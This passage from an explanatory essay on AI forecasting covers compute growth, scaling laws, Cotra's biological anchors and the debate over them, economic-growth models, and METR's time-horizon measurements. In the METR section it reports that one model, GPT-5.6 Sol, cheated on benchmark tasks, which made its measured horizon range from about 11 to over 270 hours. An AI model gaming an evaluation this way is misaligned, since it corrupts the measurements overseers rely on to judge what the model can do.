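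Companies rarely published this number, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated it in two ways. Their example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning in 2012. One method counts the arithmetic:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

Each step is a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2. The 3 allows for the extra work of adjusting the network after each guess. The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's designers had run two graphics cards for five or six days, and each card could perform 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second:

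2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations

The 0.33 is a guess, based on experience, at how much of a card's peak speed a real program achieves. The two methods agree closely here, though Amodei and Hernandez aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly matters on this graph. According to the original summary in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

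They later added models going back to 1959, and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. They expected cost to end the faster growth eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. They wrote that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse immediately.

The growth continued, but at about half that speed. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of the 2018 graph, used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations, or 300,000 times as many as AlexNet. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about the same amount. If the amount had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it.

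*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and co-authors, used a larger set of models and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the decade from 2012. Over ten years, that is about a two-million-fold increase, compared with 40-billion-fold for a doubling time of 3.4 months. A more recent estimate is slightly slower, at 3.6-fold growth a year, or one doubling every six and a half months. John Crox made this estimate using Epoch AI's data and the companies' own plans, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

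### How much of the growth is money

Kurzweil's chart shows price-performance, but training compute also rises when a company buys more chips or runs them for longer, which OpenAI considered the main cause of the growth it had found. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, a 3.6-fold annual rise in training compute splits as follows.

| Source of growth | Each year | Over ten years |
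|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.49 times | 54 times |
| Bigger budgets and longer runs | 2.42 times | about 6,800 times |
| Training compute | 3.6 times | about 370,000 times |

Cheaper computing accounts for only about 30% of the doublings in training compute. The rest come from higher spending, which cannot keep growing this fast for long. At that rate, a company that started with a $100 million training run would be paying about $680 billion for one a decade later.

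The split also helps explain how Kurzweil's date for human-level AI could hold up much better than his price curve. His formula implies that price-performance would improve about 1,200-fold between 2012 and 2022. Actual chips fell far short of this, but the compute used in the largest training runs rose about two-million-fold because companies were willing to pay for it.

### Scaling laws

A graph of training compute is a graph of effort, and Moravec had offered only loose examples of machines becoming more capable as hardware improved. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues measured the connection for language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that the error in these predictions falls along a power law as compute rises, provided that the model's size and the amount of text grow too:

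L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. L is the prediction error, defined so that e^(−L) is the probability the model typically gives to the actual next word.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Error | Probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 26% |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%, so halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. On a log-log chart the points form a straight line. Kaplan's line ran through measurements of actual models over many orders of magnitude, while Kurzweil never had such measurements linking computing power to intelligence. A company could also use the line to estimate how well a large model would perform before paying to train it.

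Kaplan's formula lasted about two years. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that it recommended models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with the same compute. They also added a minimum error to their equation, since no program can predict text perfectly. The error falls more and more slowly toward this minimum, rather than toward zero as it would under a pure power law.

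Prediction error is an imperfect measure of ability because it averages over every word in a text, and most words are easy or unimportant. A model could lower its error by learning how sports reporters write or by learning algebra. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time. A smooth, slow fall in error can therefore produce a sudden gain in what people can use the model for, and the scaling law doesn't indicate when. Companies have also learned to improve models after training them to predict text, for example by rewarding correct solutions, which can raise ability without improving text prediction.

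### From a brain to a date

To predict from computing power when advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much computing power it requires. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in 2020. The foundation was the largest funder of AI safety work, with about $20 billion according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute, so her estimate could affect a great deal of spending. She released 169 pages as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

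Cotra asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began with the brain's computing speed. Her central figure, from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. That figure estimates the computation needed to run a brain, but she also needed to estimate the computation required to train a model. Since nobody knows what corresponds to training in a brain, she used six guesses, her "biological anchors".

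The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra raised this estimate because machines built by engineers are usually less efficient than natural ones. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10²¹ of these ancestors were alive at any time, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm.

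Three more anchors suppose a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. Its training compute is

operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Kaplan-style scaling laws supply the number of examples. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting a word, or months for running a research project. Cotra had no way to measure it and considered it her largest uncertainty, so she used short-, medium- and long-horizon versions. The genome anchor is similar to the long-horizon version but gives the model only as many adjustable numbers as there are bytes in human DNA.

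Epoch AI lists the medians and the weights that Cotra gave them. All assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
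| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra then estimated what a project could afford each year. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, these trends multiply a project's "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 2.5 each year after 2025, or tenfold roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, growing by the 13 factors of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes more than three decades, and longer once prices and budgets reach their limits.

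For each year, the model multiplies each anchor's weight by the chance that the affordable compute would be enough under that anchor, then adds the results. An anchor with a 15% weight and a 60% chance would add nine percentage points. The total probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

Cotra's forecast follows Moravec's outline. He and Kurzweil had also compared the brain's speed with the falling price of computing to estimate when affordable computers would match it, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places Cotra's work in a line of forecasts that begins with them. But Cotra changed nearly every step. She estimated the cost of training, let budgets grow, included better algorithms, and expected chip prices to fall at a steady rate and then level off, whereas Kurzweil had expected them to fall faster and faster. She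 also gave probabilities across a century instead of a single date.

### The trick that never works

Yudkowsky thought the changes made no difference because the method itself was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", he went through the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil, an unnamed person from about 2006 who had calculated the computing done by evolution, and finally Open Philanthropy. Each had found a mistake in the previous forecast and corrected it by choosing a different biological quantity.

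He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless. He argued that brains and chips also use computation differently, and that people take comparisons of their computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

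Yudkowsky also objected to treating better algorithms as a reduction in the computing power needed. If that requirement halves every two or three years, the algorithms of 2021 were about 50 times as efficient as those of 2006. Researchers should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 using 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power. He did not believe this, because some of the new methods did things the old ones could not do at any practical scale. He expected researchers to find another such method long before anyone paid for the brute-force training in Cotra's model. Because knowledge accumulates, he thought the real requirement would probably turn out lower than her estimate.

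Yudkowsky cited a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050, thirty years after its publication.

Cotra had anticipated part of this. Her report argued that by the time a project could afford the brute-force route, somebody would probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Epoch AI likewise describes her calculation as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended it on the same ground and added that being compared with Moravec was no embarrassment. In 1988, when most people would have dismissed the subject, Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky argued that this was impressively close if human-level AI arrives in the 2030s or sooner. He also thought that past forecasts fitted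 Platt's joke only loosely.

The upper-bound defence works only if brute force would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky doubted it, and guessed that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stall not far above GPT-3. This was too pessimistic, since models descended from GPT-3 went on improving for years. The scaling laws also weaken the comparison with watts, because Kaplan's group had found that training with more computation reduced a model's errors in a regular way, whereas nobody had found that supplying more electricity to the same program made it smarter. This supports measuring progress in compute, but not treating the brain as the endpoint.

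Other reviewers disliked the averaging. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft for Open Philanthropy in April 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, argues that combining rough guesses reduces error only if every guess has some connection to the answer. Multiplying five such guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result off by a factor of less than five, and averaging several of these results reduces the error further. The post argues that the computing done by ancient worms has no connection to the answer, and that an author who kept it in the model probably had poor grounds for the other anchors too.

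Alexander had already replied to the first half of this argument. He found that the highest and lowest anchors nearly cancel out, and that using only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The median therefore depends little on the extreme anchors, but this doesn't show that the human-brain anchor is right.

### Where the 2050 forecast went wrong

By 2026 few people who followed the field closely still expected transformative AI to take until the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributed the error mostly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but according to Crox they became three times as efficient each year. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. By Crox's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold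 she had expected, a difference of about 700 times over six years.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study by Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet than AlexNet had needed, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers had been able to aim directly at that one test, and nobody could yet aim directly at a transformative model. Later research found that the study had instead understated progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy problem with few improvements left to find, and efficiency was rising much faster on the hardest problems.

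Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noted this in passing at the time, but his main complaint was that the report was an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law would continue. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety group Apollo Research, identified the more general fault, which was that Cotra had treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers instead of giving each a range of possible values. As a result, the probability she gave to AI arriving by about 2030 was lower than her own uncertainty justified.

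GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ operations to train in 2020. With the correction, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from there, so it passed the lifetime anchor in 2025 and would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031. When Crox put the same growth rates into a later version of the model, by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, the result was 2030.

Alexander thought this vindicated most of Cotra's method. Correcting two inputs, the growth of compute and the progress of algorithms, produced a forecast that would have seemed prescient six years later, and correcting algorithms alone would have come very close. But the corrected forecast of 2030 so far matches only current opinion, and he chose which inputs to fix after learning how they had turned out. The record does support Cotra's riskiest assumption, which Yudkowsky had attacked, that progress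 would stay smooth enough to measure in effective compute. Yudkowsky did better on the date, having taken even odds on 2030 in a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan.

They still disagree about whether his reason was right. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* credits much of the recent speed-up to models that reason at length before answering, which uses more compute when answering instead of during training. The essay treats this as the kind of new method Yudkowsky predicted, while Alexander counts it as a small bend in one curve. Cotra's model left it out because she counted only training compute.

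Cotra revised her forecasts several times. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040. She had decided that AI could be transformative by automating only AI research, rather than all of science, and that short training examples might be enough for that. In October 2025 she told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that she expected AI to surpass the best human experts at every task on a computer in the early 2030s. A few months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of that year. She still thought three to five years was much more likely, but could no longer find "any solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon".

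None of these revisions came from a better estimate of the brain. Her successors have largely dropped that step. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that still counts effective compute but estimates the amount required from the length of the tasks AI can already do.

### Economic history as a forecast

Another group of forecasters looked at economic history rather than brains and chips. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In each period the economy grew about a hundred times as fast as in the one before, and output rose a few hundredfold before the next began. If the pattern held, a fourth period might start within a century, and the economy would then double in days. Hanson said the data suggested this only weakly. Three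 periods provide only two transitions to extrapolate from, and the first happened before anyone kept records.

Hanson's curve is a set of steps. Other writers have interpreted the same history as one continuous acceleration, like the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population. In "1960: the year the singularity was cancelled", Alexander (2019) argued that this hyperbola ended in the 1960s because population growth began to slow, so rising wealth no longer produced more researchers at the old rate.

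A small model shows why AI might change this. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers, and suppose that each researcher improves technology by a certain percentage:

dA/dt = kLA

While food limits the population (L), L rises in proportion to technology (A). The rate at which technology improves is then proportional to A², so technology grows hyperbolically. When people have fewer children as they get richer, L stops following A. If L is constant, technology grows exponentially, which resembles the steady growth of about 2% a year in the richest economies. If AI can do research as well as people, a company can turn income into researchers by buying chips, which takes months instead of a generation. Better technology then raises income, which pays for more researchers, so L is again proportional to A.

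Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) models a similar switch, in which growth is exponential while people of constant intelligence design the machines and hyperbolic once the machines take over. As an illustration, he assumed that machine performance doubles every 18 months and that people start 100 times ahead. The machines then catch up in about ten years and become infinitely intelligent 2.2 years later. More usefully, he showed that this result depends heavily on how the designer's intelligence affects growth. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of that intelligence, the machines follow Kurzweil's double exponential instead and never become infinitely intelligent. Kendiukhov also pointed out that data from before the switch cannot be used to tell which of these will happen, because growth up to that point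 is exponential in both cases.

Research may also get harder as technology advances, as it has with computer chips. That could stop A from exploding in the small model. But economies grow by adding machines as well as ideas. If machines could do all work, including building more machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and output could grow exponentially without new ideas. Any continuing improvement in technology would make it grow faster than that. Cotra made the same point to Wiblin when she spoke of AIs and robots closing "the full loop" of making more AIs and robots.

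This result depends on AI doing all of the work. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of the work in an economy almost free, but people must still do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Output can then rise about tenfold before people become the limit, which would be extraordinary but not hyperbolic growth. Much of the dispute between economists and AI forecasters is about how much work people will still have to do, and for how long.

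Roodman gave the economic history its most careful statistical treatment in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), also for Open Philanthropy. In his model, output Y grows according to

dY/dt = sY^(1+b) + random shocks

When b is zero, the model gives exponential growth, and any value above zero makes output infinite at a definite date. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output over the last twelve thousand years and found that b was well above zero. The random shocks let him calculate a range of dates, with a median of 2047, instead of the single date von Foerster had given. He took the result to mean that the world economy might be less stable than its recent history suggests, and did not expect output to become infinite.

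Roodman's median forecast is less informative than it looks, because growth since about 1970 has been slower than the fitted curve and the model treats the shortfall as bad luck that could end at any time. Smaller families are a lasting cause of the slowdown because they mean fewer researchers, and there is no reason to expect growth to return to the curve unless something replaces those researchers. The ancient figures are also mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person, so most of Roodman's hyperbola repeats von Foerster's population curve, and the two should not count as independent evidence.

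In a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson defined explosive growth as 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. He found that many of economists' standard growth models predict this if AI can substitute for human labour across nearly the whole economy. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible within this century but far from certain. He treated the long historical curve as a reason not to rule it out, and based the case for expecting it on automation. His 2023 model combined forecasting from computing power and from economic history by adding AI's effect on its own development to Cotra's framework, which moved her median from 2053 to 2043.

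Cotra described the opposing view to Wiblin. Electricity, cars, television and computers all arrived during the past 150 years, yet none lifted growth in the leading economies above about 2%. On this view, new technology seems to keep growth at that level. These sceptics also distrust estimates of output for 3000 BC. Kendiukhov cites William Nordhaus, who in 2015 tested economic data for signs of an approaching singularity and concluded that it was not near.

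But both sides would expect the past century of 2% growth and the absence of an explosion since Roodman and Davidson wrote, because the feedback theory also predicts steady growth for as long as people do the research. GDP may be slow to show a change even if one comes, because goods that AI makes almost free add little to it. Cotra therefore wants AI companies to report whether they are making discoveries faster and how much of their work they have handed over to AI, including the approval of other AIs' work.

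## Capability trend lines and models of acceleration, 2023 to 2026

Cotra used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how much effective compute an advanced AI would need. Leopold Aschenbrenner instead compared AI models with schoolchildren.

### Adding powers of ten

In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner counts progress in powers of ten. A tenfold increase in training compute and a tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency together add two powers of ten of effective compute. He thought training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half a power of ten a year.

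| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 powers of ten | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

This part of the forecast has held up. According to Crox's later figures, which Alexander used to correct Cotra's model, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, almost exactly one order of magnitude.

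The link between compute and ability is much less secure. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. If increasing compute about 100,000-fold had taken AI from preschool to high school, he reasoned, another increase of that size should take it past people with doctorates. This assumes that multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same amount of ability, and that school ages measure ability on an even scale. Kaplan's scaling laws support neither assumption, since they only relate compute to errors in predicting text. Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and acknowledged that progress could stall if companies ran out of text to train on.

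Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it work through a problem in steps. He could not put these changes on the same scale as compute, but one of them, letting models reason for longer, led to his best prediction. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred word fragments, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Several months of thought would take millions of fragments, or four more powers of ten. In a study of the board game Hex, 1.2 powers of ten more computing during play had replaced one power of ten of training, so he guessed that four more powers of ten of reasoning might be worth about three of training. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, three months after the essay. Aschenbrenner had foreseen this by asking what was holding models back, and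 he could not have predicted it from the trend lines on his graphs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR offered a more concrete scale, the length of task that an AI can complete. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers automatically. METR began with 170 tasks and used 228 from January 2026. The procedure has five steps:

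1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a log scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

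The curve in step 3 is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where t is the time people take and p is the model's chance of success. METR chooses a and b separately for each model. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

For example, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points fix b at about 0.56 and determine the rest of GPT-5's curve.

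| Time people take | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5 completed two-thirds of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of day-long ones. These are averages over very different tasks. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

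As Fithian points out, METR does not use release dates to fit the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. By August 2025 the pace had increased. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table gives some of METR's results.

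| Model | Result published | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | – |

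The later intervals are very wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 METR added a notice to the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was another problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

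METR published a new version of the graph on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

A time horizon of a working week is far above the original trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, a doubling every seven months would have reached less than seven hours by November 2026. A doubling every four months, the pace of 2024 and 2025, would have reached about 32 hours. The result was also near the top of Cotra's range. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records her January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

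Under METR's seven-month doubling trend, AI would have reached month-long tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. Getting there from 40 hours takes only about two more doublings, which would come by mid-2027 at the current pace and by early 2028 at the seven-month pace.

### What the hours leave out

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. Many readers took it to be how long an AI can work on its own, and in January 2026 METR published a statement by one of the graph's main authors correcting this and other misreadings. An AI that succeeds at a task is usually much faster than the people METR timed. Those people knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often need less.

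Critics' most serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Each has clear instructions and a definite test of success, while real work usually involves other people and goals that are not fully specified. METR agreed that models do worse on messier tasks and that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. It found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

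This objection has become more important as companies have begun training models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers. This method is easiest to use on tasks where a program can check the answer, as it can on METR's tasks. The January statement admits that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tests than the ones companies build for training, which is hard.

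In its November update, METR tried to measure the gap. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

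Epoch AI got a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models in the title, which were the best in the world by Epoch AI's index of general capability. Together with Naam's comparison of forecasts and companies' internal figures, this is good evidence that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in an ordinary job. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from lower levels.

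The human timings are another weak point. METR usually had about four attempts at each task, and for 29% of tasks it had no valid timings and relied on an expert's estimate. In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the timings are systematically wrong by as much as one person differs from another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts makes the horizons 28% to 47% longer. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

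Measurement errors have little effect on the long-run doubling time because the horizons cover such a large range. They grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is more than 14 doublings. If METR had underestimated its longest tasks by a factor of two, correcting the error would add one doubling over the same seven years and shorten the doubling time by only about 7%. The recent acceleration is less certain because it depends on a few doublings at the top of the range, where METR has the fewest timings. There were about two and a half doublings from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, so the same error would change the pace by 40%. METR acknowledged this problem in January. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, whose quicker times would make the hardest tasks look too short and progress look slower than it was.

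The 50% threshold is statistically convenient because success rates near the middle are the easiest to estimate, but it is a poor guide to what a company can delegate. METR says that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than METR has in total. Even the 80% figures depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternatives would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

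Fithian's finding that some tenfold steps are easier than others also affects how to read the trend. AI finds tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes almost equally hard, so a model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, so nearly three of the doublings that followed required little improvement. Later doublings have been harder to achieve but have come faster.

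METR still stands by the slope of the long-run trend and says that nobody should care whether one model scores 10% or 20% above another.

### A curve that speeds up

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research in 2027. One version of the forecast behind it extended METR's graph but made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

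D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

With D at four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The curve is hyperbolic, though steeper than von Foerster's:

H = C / (T − t)^6.6

The exponent is 6.6 because that many successive cuts of 10% halve the time remaining.

The argument for such a curve is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no limit to the length of task it could complete. For a horizon to become infinite, the line on the log scale must eventually bend upwards. METR considers this a good argument, but it doesn't show when the line will bend or how sharply. METR noted that the timing and sharpness of the bend could move the AI Futures Project's date for the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

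A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. One of titotal's main objections was that the accelerating curve had little evidence behind it, yet made the starting point almost irrelevant. The forecast date therefore depends much more on the assumed curve than on how capable today's AI is. With a starting horizon of one hour and a first doubling time of four months, the curve reaches month-long tasks in about 22 months. With a starting horizon of 3.6 seconds, a thousandth as long, it takes about 34 months. On a plain exponential, the lower starting point would add 40 months instead of about 12.

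By the end of 2025, AI 2027's curve was well ahead of the data. A commenter on tdo's post read the curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by then. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, and no model released in 2025 came near four hours. Doubling METR's 80% figures, the largest adjustment consistent with its March note, would not have closed the gap. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario had predicted a top score of 85% on a standard programming test by the end of August, when the actual top score was 75%.

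The simpler claim that a hyperbola fits METR's data better than an exponential has already failed. It rested on a faulty comparison, and the dates predicted from it have passed. METR had also tried a hyperbola in its first paper and found that the exponential fitted much better.

A trend line can also bend upwards when none of the trends it combines is accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with ten times the revenue of one growing tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third,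 although neither company has sped up. METR's graph also combines different companies and training methods, so its faster pace since 2024 could be the start of a continuing acceleration or could just reflect a faster-growing method taking over from a slower one.

### A curve that levels off

The Wharton researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani instead modeled the trend as levelling off, with an inflection point in June 2025. The best models of that summer had time horizons of one and a half to two hours, and the curve's ceiling would have been twice that, or three to four hours. Opus 4.5 had passed that ceiling before the paper appeared in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than ten times as long.

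Ge and colleagues' evidence for the S-curve had the same flaw as the case for the hyperbola. They measured each curve's error in plain hours, although METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms. By this measure, the error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for the exponential, but the paper acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason. They dated the inflection points to November 2024 and June 2026. When one technology flattens as the next takes off, their product can look exponential for years, much like Kurzweil's chain of paradigms. In this model, progress continues only if there is another breakthrough as important as reasoning. Its forecast diverged from METR's exponential in July 2026, and no slowdown had appeared by November.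 Five months is a short test, though, and continued growth would still be consistent with the model if new breakthroughs had occurred.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 update, also predicted a slowdown, in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent tenfold yearly growth to reinforcement learning. Companies began by using very little computing for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The doubling time is about the same with 2026 nearly over, but the slowdown could still come in 2027.

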